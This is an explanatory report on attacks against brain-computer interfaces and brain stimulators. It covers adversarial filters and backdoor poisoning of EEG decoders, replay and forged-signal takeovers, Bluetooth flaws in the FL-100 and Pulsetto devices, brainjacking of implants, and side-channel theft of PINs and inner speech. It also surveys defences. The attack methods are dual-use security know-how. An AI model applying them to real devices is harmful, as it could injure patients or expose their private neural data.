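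The filter is a square table of numbers, W, that replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all the channels. If W is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the signal passes through unchanged. The attacker looks for a W close to the identity that spoils the decoder's answers:

min_W E[ −L(f_θ(Wx), y) + α · MSE(Wx, x) ]

The first term rewards a high loss. The second is the mean squared difference between the filtered and original signals, and α sets its weight. The researchers searched for the largest α that still reduced the decoder to guessing, since a larger α means less distortion. The filter combines only measurements taken at the same moment, so it can run on a live signal without knowing what comes next or when a trial starts.

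When EEGNet was tested on people whose data it had trained on, the filter cut its accuracy from 74.0% to 50.1% in error detection and from 80.7% to 48.3% in the P300 task, where guessing scores 50%. In a four-answer version of the imagined-movement task, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 25.2%, where guessing scores 25%. Random filters of similar size had almost no effect on EEGNet. The filters also transferred between models, so an attacker could design one using a substitute decoder.

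The same paper used a filter as the trigger for a backdoor. With 5% of the training trials poisoned, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the size of the dataset. For EEGNet in error detection, it was 45.9% when the decoder trained on one person and 92.0% when it trained on 15 people. Given the dataset sizes, about 14 trials were poisoned in the first case and 255 in the second.

These results fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. They are weaker evidence for this, though, because training on 15 people also changes what the decoder learns.

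Jiang and colleagues studied the shared recordings that developers use for transfer learning. Their paper had already appeared in a journal in 2023. In their scenario, a developer downloads recordings of several people, unaware that some contain the pulse, and adapts them to a new user. The adaptation rescales each person's signals so that the relationships between channels match on average:

x̂ = R^(−1/2) x

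R is the average of x·xᵀ over that person's trials, which measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together. The backdoor still worked after this step and carried over to the new user, whose own recordings were clean.

The researchers also chose which trials to poison instead of picking them at random. The best methods favoured trials that a decoder classified confidently, and some also spread the choices across the dataset. The researchers reasoned that a pulse able to overturn a clear case would also overturn a doubtful one. With 5% of the trials poisoned, selection raised the attack's average success rate over four datasets from 82.8% to 92.7% against EEGNet, from 68.1% to 89.0% against DeepCNN, and from 27.0% to 62.3% against ShallowCNN, a smaller network. With 10% poisoned, the attack still worked when the attacker selected trials using a different decoder from the developer's.

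### The NERVE attacks

In September 2026, Tarkhani, Akkogiounoglou and colleagues released *NERVE Attacks*, a preprint on the whole chain from the headset's radio to the trained model. Madhavapeddy (2026), one of its co-authors, summarises it in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces*. The name stands for five kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | How it works |
|---|---|
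| Neuro-mimetic forgery | The attacker synthesises a plausible brain signal without any recordings of the user |
| Evasion via desynchronisation | A shift of a fraction of a second moves the useful part of the signal outside the stretch the decoder examines |
| Replay-based hijacking | The attacker records a real signal and sends it again to repeat the command |
| Vein tapping | The attacker exploits unencrypted radio links, missing login checks, readable model files or faulty software |
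| Embedded backdoors | A tampered model responds to a trigger that resembles an eye blink, a muscle twitch or mains interference |

The team built a testing framework called EEGle, which Madhavapeddy credits with exposing 17 new attacks specific to brain interfaces. He also says language models can now supply the physiological details needed to forge a signal for an imagined movement, so an attacker no longer needs to know neuroscience.

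The main demonstration targeted the BCI game from CYBATHLON 2024, a competition for assistive technology. Players move a cursor, steer a wheelchair and use a robotic arm to operate an ice machine. The researchers took over all three tasks in about eight seconds, using replayed recordings, altered replays and synthetic signals. In the ice machine task, a wrong classification tipped the arm over.

The false signals controlled a complete application, which goes further than changing the label on a stored trial. But Madhavapeddy does not specify which of the 17 attacks ran on physical headsets and which on recordings, or whether a person was wearing a headset during the takeover. The wheelchair and arm were also part of a game, so the attack does not show that any particular wheelchair or prosthesis on sale is vulnerable. The team's earlier study, in 2022, provides firmer evidence about products,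 having found more than 300 vulnerabilities in the software of commercial headsets.

Replay and forgery replace the user's signal instead of perturbing it, which avoids most of the four obstacles. An attacker who controls the link to the decoder therefore has little need for carefully calculated noise. A backdoor would be more useful to someone who can only add a little interference from outside, or who wants the manipulated signal to pass inspection.

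None of these papers reports a criminal attack on a decoder.

### From the scalp to implanted electrodes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Wu and colleagues reviewed attacks on systems that read the body's signals, and almost every study they found concerned EEG or heart recordings. They suggested that electrodes placed on the surface of the brain might become targets in future.

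An implant's decoder also learns from data, so poisoning and evasion are possible in principle, but the success rates may be very different. Implanted electrodes pick up different signals and interference, and an outsider may find it harder to add a pulse to those signals. If a decoder is calibrated only on its own user, an attacker also has no shared dataset to poison. But a successful attack could do more harm. Some epilepsy implants detect the start of a seizure and stimulate the brain to stop it. Wu and colleagues warn that fooling the detector could drain the battery or make the treatment useless, but they cite no test of this on an implant. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Aminifar made a seizure detector miss most of the seizures in EEG recordings.

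*Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces Must Be Prioritized* (2021) describes eight attacks on newer implants, each of which would stimulate or inhibit neurons directly. Its results concern brain activity and do not show how easily an attacker could fool an implant's decoder.

### Defences and what they cost

Researchers have tested few defences on EEG decoders. By 2021, Wu and colleagues had found only two for brain-computer interfaces. Hussein and colleagues used adversarial training on a model that predicts epileptic seizures, and both its accuracy and its robustness improved. Sadeghi and colleagues reported that a simple classifier, which detects whether someone's eyes are open, could be tuned to be both accurate and secure.

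Results from other fields are less encouraging. Wu and colleagues cite a general review in which a robust network lost about 10% of its accuracy on ordinary inputs and still failed against stronger attacks. They also report that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computing. The loss may differ for EEG, but many of these decoders have little accuracy to spare. If EEGNet lost 10 percentage points on imagined movement, it would fall from 63% to 53%, close to guessing.

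Choosing a smaller network may not be a reliable defense, since ShallowCNN's resistance depended on the trigger. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, it resisted the pulse and was about as accurate as the larger networks. But in the P300 task, even with randomly chosen poison, a smooth sine wave succeeded against it in 65.3% of trials, compared with 31.8% for the pulse. The filter backdoor succeeded in more than 96% of trials when ShallowCNN was trained on data from several people.

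A separate detector could reject suspicious signals before they reach the decoder. One detector for heart recordings compares the signal with the patient's blood pressure, which depends on the same heartbeat. It caught subtle alterations with over 90% accuracy. No other measurement is as closely tied to EEG, but Wu and colleagues suggest combining EEG with measurements such as eye movements, so that an attacker has to forge them all. *Adversarial resilience in EEG based BCI systems*, by Lakas, Hernández-Orallo and Calafate, proposes one system that both detects adversarial signals and classifies genuine ones. An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both it and the decoder.

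Developers need to check training data for backdoors. Counting the labels for each contributor would have exposed the one in the original pulse experiment, because all the poisoned trials came from one person and had the same label. In the imagined-movement dataset, that person appeared to have imagined moving both feet 160 times and never the right hand. Jiang and colleagues' attack is harder to catch this way because it changes a few labels for each of several people. They acknowledge that averaging many poisoned trials might reveal the trigger, since the brain's varying activity tends to cancel out and a fixed pattern does not. Shifting the pulse randomly from trial to trial would blur that average.

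Encryption and login checks would make replay and forgery harder, but they cannot remove a backdoor already in the model. Madhavapeddy also reports no published protection against desynchronisation. A developer could try training the decoder on recordings with shifted timing to make it less sensitive to small delays. This would offer only limited protection in a P300 speller, because the decoder uses the delay between a flash and the brain's response to identify the letter the user wants.

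## Security flaws in brain stimulators and implants

A brain stimulator delivers whatever current its settings specify, so an attacker who can change those settings does not need to fool a decoder. On 13 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported such a flaw in the Flow FL-100, a headset for treating depression at home. Anyone within Bluetooth range could alter the stimulation and override its safety limits. The manufacturer has released a fix, and CISA knew of no attacks.

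The flaw in the FL-100 was in access control, the part of a system that controls who may give it commands, and involved no learned model. Patients wear the device on their heads and can take it off if something feels wrong. The same flaw would be more dangerous in an implant, which the patient cannot remove. Some newer implants also use a decoder to time stimulation, which gives an attacker another way to change the current.

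### One credential for every headset

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the FL-100 headset on 8 December 2025, six years after it went on sale in the European Union and the UK. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), the headset sends a 2-milliamp current through electrodes on the scalp for 30 minutes at a time. Patients use it five times a week for three weeks and then up to three times a week. A phone app starts and stops the current over Bluetooth and checks that the patient has not exceeded the daily and weekly limits. Clinicians can set the stimulation parameters through a website.

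Every FL-100 headset accepted the same undocumented credential, a secret code built into the device, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* (2026). Anyone with the code could connect without the usual identity check. This is much weaker than giving each headset its own code, because an attacker could buy one headset, find the code in private and use it on all the others. The danger was well known. *Brainjacking* (2016), by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, mentions a US Department of Homeland Security alert about unchangeable passwords in medical devices.

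CISA's official advisory, *Flow Neuroscience FL-100*, does not say how much current an altered headset could deliver, so the possible injury is unknown. In the trial that led to approval, the side effects of normal use included skin burns, headaches and worsening depression. A stronger or longer current might make some of these more likely.

An attacker could also withhold the treatment. For the trial's control group, the same headset raised the current to 1 milliamp, let it fall to zero within a minute, and repeated this at the end of the session. If an attacker made a patient's headset do this, the patient might not notice that the treatment was missing. Some patients might notice, however, because the FDA lists unblinding as a weakness of the trial, meaning that participants could work out which treatment they were getting.

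### How the flaw scored 8.1

CISA gave the flaw a severity of 8.1 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate security flaws. For a flaw like this one, the score is the sum of two numbers:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

ease of attack = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA rated the loss of confidentiality as none (0) and the losses of integrity and availability as high (0.56 each). The impact is therefore 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44), or about 5.18. V depends on how close the attacker has to be, and is 0.62 for Bluetooth range. K is 0.77 because the attack is simple. P and U are both 0.85, because the attacker needs no account and the patient need not do anything. These values give an ease of attack of about 2.84. Impact and ease of attack add up to just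 over 8.0, which the standard rounds up to 8.1. If the attack worked over the internet, V would be 0.85 and the score 9.1.

The formula doesn't account for how much current the headset could deliver or how many people own one, so a flaw with the same ratings in an office printer would also score 8.1.

The score is 7.2 under the newer version 4.0 of the standard, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18164* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists both scores. NIST's entry lists only the 7.2 and rates the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as none. These ratings contradict CISA's advisory and the entry's own description of an attacker changing the stimulation, so someone probably swapped them.

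### The fix and the evidence of attacks

CISA tells patients to install the latest firmware, the software inside the headset, through the Flow app. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18164* (2026), an entry in a security flaw tracker, dates the fixed version to July 2026, so the fix apparently came out before the flaw became public. The advisory's other recommendations, such as firewalls, are standard text for industrial systems and would not stop someone from connecting to a headset over Bluetooth.

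When CISA published the flaw, nobody had reported any public exploitation of it. OffSeq also lists no attacks and no published attack code, but warns that a lack of evidence does not prove safety. An attacker only has to be near the patient, and internet monitoring would not detect a Bluetooth connection in someone's home. But having to be nearby makes it impractical to attack thousands of patients at once.

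### Pulsetto and other worn devices

Two days earlier, on 11 August 2026, CISA had published a flaw in the Pulsetto, a device worn on the neck to stimulate the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with many organs. Lutra Security's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026) reports that the device carries out several hidden Bluetooth commands that its own app never sends. The commands are unencrypted, and the device does not check who sent them. viry.cz's *CVE-2026-18844* reproduces CISA's warning that an attacker could use them to disable electrical safety mechanisms or change other output settings. The scores are the same as Flow's, and A.C. Buglione reported both flaws.

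Pulsetto did not answer CISA's requests to work on the problem, which affects every version of the device, so CISA could only suggest that users contact the company. The hidden commands work only while the device is on, so owners can reduce the risk by switching it off after each session.

Two other manufacturers did not respond to researchers' reports of flaws in their devices. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2671* concerns the Mendi headset, which measures brain activity for training exercises. The headset sends sensitive information without encryption, though this flaw would be hard to exploit. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2756* concerns the NeoRhythm, another wearable device, which does not check who is connecting over Bluetooth. Four cases are too few to show how common such flaws are, particularly since researchers may choose devices that look weak.

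### The Yale threat model for implants

Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Yale University, apply the same scoring system, CVSS, to implants in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They imagine a typical patient with a modern wireless implant and classify the risks by the four kinds of access in CVSS.

| Access | How the attacker gets in | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
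| Physical | Through the implant's own hardware | Reading unencrypted data stored on it |
| Local | Through a direct connection, such as a paired phone | Installing an update that disables the implant or takes it over; changing settings; intercepting data |
| Adjacent | From another machine on the same local network | Changing settings; intercepting data; using wireless connections the implant does not need |
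| Network | From anywhere on the internet | The same as for adjacent access, but from any distance |

They discuss physical access only briefly because the hardware is inside the body. An attack like the one on the FL-100 would count as adjacent access and an unauthorised change of settings.

The researchers list seven possible consequences and consider four unique to BCIs: unwanted movement, unwanted brain stimulation, false images from a visual implant, and false words from a speech implant. Other medical devices can also leak data or carry out an attacker's commands. A disabled implant is only partly a special case, because a brain implant might need surgery, while most other devices sit outside the body or are easy to reset.

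Some of these distinctions are doubtful. Schroder and colleagues also describe malicious software updates as unique to BCIs, yet they cite a report of researchers putting malware on a pacemaker. They set out to predict how likely each risk is, but their tables contain no probabilities. They expect the average patient to face mostly low-skilled, opportunistic attackers and a prominent person to face more targeted attacks.

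They also cite a 2020 survey in which seven leading BCI products had no encryption for stored data or data in transit. The survey is too old to show what current products do, and it came from another Yale project, which was developing its own low-power chip, HALO. It suggests that the products lacked encryption because encryption uses power and an implant has little to spare.

Schroder and colleagues make four recommendations:

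- **Updates:** Manufacturers should deliver software without surgery, check that nobody has altered it, and let the implant return to an earlier version if an update fails.
- **Logins:** The implant should check who is connecting and what they may do. For example, a clinician could use one login to view data and another to change settings. Patients should be able to reset or block a login.
- **Connections:** Patients should be able to turn off the wireless link and remove devices they no longer trust, since the implant needs a connection only for tasks such as transferring data or changing settings.
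- **Encryption:** The implant should encrypt everything it sends or receives. Encrypting stored data can be optional if the implant has no physical port.

Proper logins would have prevented the Flow attack, but encryption alone would not have, because an attacker with a valid credential can open their own encrypted connection. Similarly, checking that an update came from the manufacturer would not block a malicious file from someone who had stolen the manufacturer's keys, as happened with LiteLLM.

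### What altered stimulation could do

Deep brain stimulation is the most common brain implant treatment that an attacker could misuse. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and an implanted pulse generator sends current through them. By 2016, more than 100,000 people had received the treatment, mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Pycroft and colleagues, several of them neurosurgeons at Oxford, used the term "brainjacking" for unauthorised control of such an implant.

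Some attacks on brain stimulators require no knowledge of the patient. An attacker could switch the stimulator off, and although most patients could turn it back on, a sudden stop can cause severe rebound symptoms in several conditions. Repeated requests for data can drain the battery. An attacker might also damage brain tissue by increasing the voltage and length of each pulse, though the evidence of such damage comes from experiments on cats. A pulse's charge is its current multiplied by its duration, and a higher voltage drives more current, so doubling both voltage and duration quadruples the charge. Most stimulators block dangerous settings, but an attacker might be able to bypass those limits.

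Other attacks depend on knowing why the patient has the implant. In Parkinson's disease, fast pulses, at 130 a second or more, usually improve movement, while much slower ones can leave it worse than with no stimulation. For some chronic pain, slow pulses bring relief and faster ones can increase the pain. An attacker could also stimulate nearby tissue by switching to a different contact on the electrode. In ordinary treatment, poorly placed stimulation has caused uncontrollable crying, panic, mania and compulsive gambling.

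The attack that most concerned Pycroft and colleagues involves the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that helps process rewards. An attacker could stimulate it whenever the patient did something the attacker wanted, which might reinforce that behaviour. The attacker would need to control the implant for a long time and watch the patient, and few people had electrodes in this region. Pycroft and colleagues call several of their scenarios highly speculative.

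The evidence for these effects comes mostly from side effects that doctors recorded during treatment. It shows that altered settings can harm patients, but there is little evidence that an outsider could choose the effect, which depends on the patient's anatomy and the exact position of the electrodes. However, an attacker who knew nothing about the patient could try different settings until one caused distress.

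### When a decoder controls the current

A conventional stimulator follows a schedule that a clinician has set. A closed-loop stimulator also records brain activity and adjusts the current in response. Some epilepsy implants already do this, and Sirbu, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe a design that would treat seizures without contacting any outside equipment. A simple rule for such a device is:

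uₜ = A if f_θ(xₜ) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here xₜ is the latest stretch of recorded brain activity, f_θ(xₜ) is the decoder's score for an approaching seizure, τ is the threshold for acting, and A is the pulse the clinician approved. The output uₜ is the stimulation the patient receives at that moment.

Even if the manufacturer protects every command that could change A or τ with a strong login, an attacker who can add a false signal to xₜ or poison the data that determines θ can still cause a pulse when the patient doesn't need one or prevent one during a seizure. The replayed recordings that Madhavapeddy describes moved a wheelchair in a game, but in a closed loop the same kind of signal could trigger a current in someone's brain.

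The decoder's error rate matters because the decoder makes so many decisions. If it checks for seizures once a second, it makes 86,400 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cause about 86 unnecessary pulses a day, and an attack that raised the rate to 5% would cause about 4,300. A separate circuit could limit the number of pulses regardless of the decoder's output. That would reduce the harm from false alarms, but it could cut off treatment on a day with many seizures, and it would not help with seizures the decoder missed. Each pulse also changes the brain activity the decoder reads next, so one error could lead to others.

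Closed-loop stimulators adjust themselves, so patients and clinicians need to change the settings less often. Pycroft and colleagues noted that manufacturers could therefore make the settings harder to reach. They also noted that some experimental systems sent data wirelessly between the sensor, the controller and the stimulator, which gave an attacker more links to interfere with.

Researchers have little direct evidence about attacks on these systems. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* tested the eight direct attacks on neurons mentioned earlier, but only in a computer model meant to represent part of a mouse's visual cortex, and it assumed the attacker already controlled the implant. The connections between the simulated neurons came from an image-processing network trained to find the way out of a maze.

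### Updates and remote processing

A decoder also needs more maintenance than a fixed stimulation schedule because brain signals change over time. Sirbu and colleagues expect devices with adaptive models to need frequent updates. Each update gives an attacker a chance to install a different model. If the decoder keeps learning from the patient's new recordings, false signals could also alter its later behaviour. But skipping updates leaves any existing flaws in the implant.

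Wires reduce some of these risks but do not remove them. *When thoughts go digital* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, notes that an attacker would struggle to get data from a wired implant without a physical connection. But the implant still depends on software updates, and a faulty or malicious update could compromise it. Cooley also recommends encrypting data that the implant sends to outside equipment for processing.

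That equipment may be a phone or a remote server, which can run a larger decoder than the implant. An attacker could then target the phone, the server or the connection. Blocking the connection could also stop treatment that depends on it, unless the implant has a simpler backup program. Processing everything inside the body avoids these problems but requires a decoder small enough to run on the implant's battery.

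### Emergency access and limited power

Strict security can also endanger a patient. Suppose someone with a brain stimulator arrives unconscious at a hospital far from home, and the staff need to check the implant or switch it off before an operation. If only the patient's phone and usual clinic can log in, they are locked out. A single emergency code for all hospitals would give the staff access, but it would recreate the Flow flaw in an implant, because a code that thousands of people know will not stay secret for long.

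Pycroft and colleagues list several partial solutions. The implant could accept a new controller only at very close range, which emergency staff could get within more easily than an attacker. Patients could also wear a small device that handles secure communication for the implant. If the implant accepted other controllers whenever that device was absent, doctors could gain access by removing it, but so could an attacker, and a patient might forget to wear it. A manufacturer could also limit emergency access to certain actions, such as restoring the last settings a clinician had approved.

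Security measures must also run on very little power. According to Sirbu and colleagues, brain tissue can tolerate a temperature rise of only about 1°C, which limits an implant to tens of milliwatts. The HALO chip uses up to 15 milliwatts, and Schroder and colleagues cite it as proof that suitable hardware can encrypt data within that limit.

An implant battery that cannot be recharged lasts from less than a year to about ten years, depending on the implant and its settings, and replacing it takes surgery. An attacker could drain the battery without logging in, because the implant uses energy whenever it receives and rejects a request. If false requests doubled its average power use, a battery meant to last six years would last three. The implant could save power by ignoring further requests after several failures, but an attacker could then trigger this limit to lock out a doctor.

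### Has anyone attacked a patient's implant?

Researchers have broken into other medical implants. In 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, used cheap equipment to bypass an insulin pump's security. Barnaby Jack later controlled a pump from 90 metres away and took control of an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms. In 2018, another group broke into a wireless nerve stimulator in a laboratory.

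Evidence of attacks on patients with brain implants is much harder to find. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018) described an attack on a deep brain stimulator as hypothetical, as far as its authors knew. The closest case in the medical literature, which clinicians reported in 2020, involved a patient who tried to change his own spinal stimulator for chronic pain through its encrypted Bluetooth connection. The device stopped working. The clinicians found no earlier reports of anyone hacking a nerve stimulator outside research.

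Attacks on brain devices will probably be rare. Far fewer people have deep brain stimulators than own a phone or use a chatbot, and far fewer still have an implanted decoder. Older stimulators communicate only at very close range, and criminals who want money have easier targets. But some attackers only want to hurt people. In 2008, someone posted flashing images on a website for people with epilepsy, apparently to trigger seizures for amusement. Dick Cheney reportedly had his defibrillator's wireless function disabled while he was US vice president, for fear of assassination.

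An attack could also go unnoticed. Pycroft and colleagues report that implants fail fairly often and that doctors rarely investigate the cause. A patient whose tremor suddenly returned would probably assume the device had failed.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA first issued guidance on planning for cybersecurity in 2014, but manufacturers did not have to follow it. In 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires companies to submit cybersecurity information when they apply to sell a new connected device. According to Schroder and colleagues, this includes plans for dealing with flaws after the device goes on sale and for informing affected patients, details of the security design, and a list of every software component. With that list, a manufacturer can quickly check whether its product contains a package that attackers have compromised.

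These rules did not keep the shared credential out of the FL-100. The FDA received Flow Neuroscience's application on 7 August 2023, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2025), after Congress had changed the law. The FDA reviewed the company's cybersecurity documents and found them adequate. Its account mentions no test of the headset itself, and a document review is unlikely to reveal an undocumented credential. The flaw may also have been in a different version of the firmware. The process after approval worked better, since a researcher reported the flaw, CISA published it and the company fixed it.

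Requiring this information also does little for people who already have older devices. Schroder and colleagues put the average life of medical devices at 10 to 30 years and note that many older ones cannot receive updates. Even a newer implant depends on its manufacturer staying in business. NeuroVista's implant needed a special handheld device for monitoring and updates, and when the company that supplied it went bankrupt, the implant lost much of its long-term usefulness.

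Many people with implanted BCIs received them in research trials, where an ethics board reviews the risks before the manufacturer applies to sell the device. *Mind the gap* (2025), which examines the oversight of these trials, warns that most of the boards have no cybersecurity expert and may not realise that someone could hack the implant.

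## What stolen brain data can reveal

An attacker who cannot control a brain device may still be able to copy its recordings. What they would learn depends on the sensor and on what else they steal. The most revealing recordings so far come from electrodes inside the brain. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that people with paralysis had only imagined saying. But the researchers could not get complete, intelligible sentences from anyone's free-form thinking, and they trained each decoder on its user's own recordings. A thief with only raw recordings would not have readable thoughts. Consumer headsets record far less detail, but their data can still help someone guess a private fact or spot a health condition.

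### Decoding imagined sentences

The four participants were aged 33 to 68 and could not speak intelligibly. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. Surgeons had implanted four to six electrode arrays in each person's brain. Each array had 64 electrodes that were 1.5 millimetres long. Most of the arrays were in the motor cortex, which controls movement, including the movements of speech. A cable attached to a connector in the skin carried the signals to a computer.

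Speech implants normally require users to try to speak, which is tiring for someone with paralysis. Kunz and colleagues tested whether imagining the words would be enough. They first used seven short words, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one participant, a simple decoder identified 72.6% of the words she imagined saying and 97.9% of those she tried to say aloud.

The two kinds of speech produced similar patterns of brain activity. In simplified notation, the recorded activity x is:

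attempted speech: x = w + m

imagined speech: x = k·w, where k is between 0 and 1

Here w is the pattern for a particular word, and k weakens that pattern when the person only imagines the word. The shift m, which the researchers call the motor-intent dimension, is roughly the same for every word and appears when the person tries to speak. Because attempted and imagined speech share w, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined speech better than chance.

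For whole sentences, the team trained decoders on up to an hour of imagined speech plus earlier recordings of attempted speech. They measured accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate is the number of words the decoder got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the real sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates for three participants were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%, or about three to five mistakes in a ten-word sentence. The decoders worked in real time, and the participants preferred imagining the words to trying to say them.

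### Thoughts the user did not mean to share

In those tests, the participants imagined sentences the researchers had chosen. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for, using tasks that people often do by talking to themselves. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in that order. While she held the sequence in memory, each of the three directions could be decoded from her brain activity with better-than-chance accuracy.

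The effect disappeared when she had only one arrow to remember, which suggests that planning the hand movements did not cause it. It also disappeared when she memorised a shape made of lines, which she could picture without words. The signal grew stronger when the researchers told her to remember the arrows verbally. The effect was weaker in a second participant.

Two participants then counted coloured shapes in a grid. The researchers restricted the decoder's output to number words, which made decoding easier. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the participants counted, by 0.48 per word for one person and 0.33 for the other. Perfect decoding would give a rise of 1 per word. With the full vocabulary restored, numbers still appeared more often during counting than during imagined sentences.

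The hardest test was open-ended thought, such as recalling a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they could not tell how well the phrases matched what participants had been thinking. Someone who stole the data would have the same problem and could not ask the participants.

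### A mental password

The team tested two ways to keep private speech out of a device's output. The first suits people who use an implant by attempting to speak. The researchers trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined speech but labelled every imagined sentence as silence. The decoder learned to output nothing during imagined speech and remained as accurate on attempted speech, helped by the motor-intent signal. They tested this only on stored recordings. Users also lose the speed and ease of imagined speech, as Michigan Public (2025) points out.

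For people who want to use imagined speech, the researchers added a password. The device decodes nothing until the user thinks of the phrase "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", which Kunz said they chose because it is distinctive and rare in conversation. In a real-time test with one participant, the system was right about whether she had thought of it 98.75% of the time (confidence interval 93.2% to 99.97%), figures that correspond to one mistake in 80 trials. Michigan Public also reports an objection that the safeguards assume people can control their thinking, though trying not to think of a phrase can bring it to mind.

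Neither safeguard would protect a stolen recording, because both control what the device outputs. The imagined words remain in the electrical signal, and a thief able to decode it could do so without the password check.

### What a thief would need

This kind of decoding took a surgical implant, many hours of a volunteer's cooperation, and a decoder trained on that person. An attacker could not expect a decoder trained on one patient to work on another, because the second patient's electrodes would sit in different places and record different neurons.

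These requirements protect a patient less if a thief breaks into the company that runs the device. The patient has already cooperated by calibrating the implant for their own use, and the company may store the decoder and the labelled training recordings with the patient's other recordings. A thief who took all three could run the decoder on the other recordings. It would work best on recordings from about the same time as the decoder, since brain signals drift. Kunz and colleagues used a decoder from the same day in their open-ended test. The thief would recover what the patient had deliberately said through the device much more accurately than any private thought, and wouldn't need to decode it if the company had saved a transcript.

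Recordings may also reveal more over time. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, a state senator who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asking what someone could read in five years from data collected today. Better algorithms could extract more from an old recording, but they cannot recover activity that the electrodes never picked up. Kunz and colleagues suggest that free-form thought may become decodable as recording technology improves, which would affect future recordings more than existing ones.

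### PIN digits and birthdays from a gaming headset

An EEG headset cannot record individual words in this way, but a malicious app can make up for some of the missing detail by choosing what the user sees. Martinovic, Davies and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), using the Emotiv EPOC, a 14-electrode gaming headset that sold for a few hundred dollars. In their threat model, the attacker publishes an app in the headset maker's app store. Such apps had unrestricted access to the raw EEG and could display any image, so the attacker needed no other malware.

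The attack uses a P300 speller to extract private information from its user. The brain produces a P300 response to things that matter to a person, such as their own name or a familiar face. The app flashes possible answers to a private question, adds up the decoder's scores for each answer, and ranks the answers by their totals. For a PIN, it showed the digits 0 to 9 in random order, 16 times each, over about 90 seconds.

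The researchers tested 28 computer science students. Each student memorised a random PIN instead of revealing a real one, and knew they would have to enter its first digit at the end, which kept that digit in mind. Before the months appeared, a message on the screen asked when the student was born.

| Private fact | Possible answers | Right by random guessing | Attack right on first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
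| First digit of the PIN | 10 | 10% | about 20% |
| Familiar face among strangers | 11 | 9% | about 20% |
| Month of birth | 12 | 8% | almost 60% |

The attack also picked out the student's debit card about 20% of the time and the area where they lived about 30% of the time. In the area test, the students helped the attacker by counting how often their own area lit up. An early attempt to identify their banks from logos failed because the students recognised all the logos.

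Martinovic and colleagues also measured the gain over guessing in a way that counts near misses. If p_k is the share of students whose correct answer came in position k of the ranking, and K is the number of possible answers, then:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

reduction in uncertainty = 1 − H / log₂ K

The best classifier reduced uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40%, depending on the question. Guessing one of ten digits involves log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty. A 15% reduction leaves 2.82 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven digits. For the month of birth, a 43% reduction turns 12 possibilities into about four. This would help an attacker who can make several guesses, but it falls far short of revealing a PIN. If an attack had the same 20% success rate for each of the four digits, its first guess at the whole PIN would be right once in 625 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 by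 chance.

In a later study, *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) confirmed that an attacker could recover part of a PIN with high probability, but described recovering all of it as a challenge. Both groups ran these attacks as research, and the students in the first study sat still and followed instructions, which real users might not do. However, the headset's electrodes were poorly placed for detecting the P300, so a better headset might reveal more.

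Stolen recordings are less useful for this attack than live access, because the thief cannot ask the person questions. But if a company also stores what was on the screen at each moment, a thief could look for responses to familiar faces or places that happened to appear.

### Identity and health

Decoders need calibration because people's brain signals differ. The same differences can help identify whose recording it is, and Martinovic and colleagues list identification and login among the earlier security uses of EEG. To name the person in a stolen recording, however, the thief needs another recording of that person for comparison. This gets harder with more candidates. If a matching program wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, a search through 10,000 users will produce about 100 false matches. Checking whether two recordings come from the same person is easier, and could link someone's anonymous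 meditation sessions to an account in their name.

Details published alongside neural data can also identify people, whatever the signal itself reveals. The neural data from the inner-speech study are public so that others can reproduce the findings, and the paper lists each participant's age, diagnosis and month of surgery, a combination that very few people share.

A company could try to remove identity from the signal before storing it. In outline, it would train a program g to alter each recording so that the device's decoder f still works but an identification model h fails:

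min_g E[ L(f(g(x)), y) − λ · L(h(g(x)), u) ]

Here y is the intended command, u is the user, and λ sets how much accuracy the company will give up for privacy. The first term keeps the decoder's loss low, and the second rewards a high loss for the identification model. As with defences against adversarial images, success against one known model proves little, because the altered signal may still contain traces that a different model could use to identify the user. A decoder that relies on features specific to its user will also lose accuracy as those features disappear.

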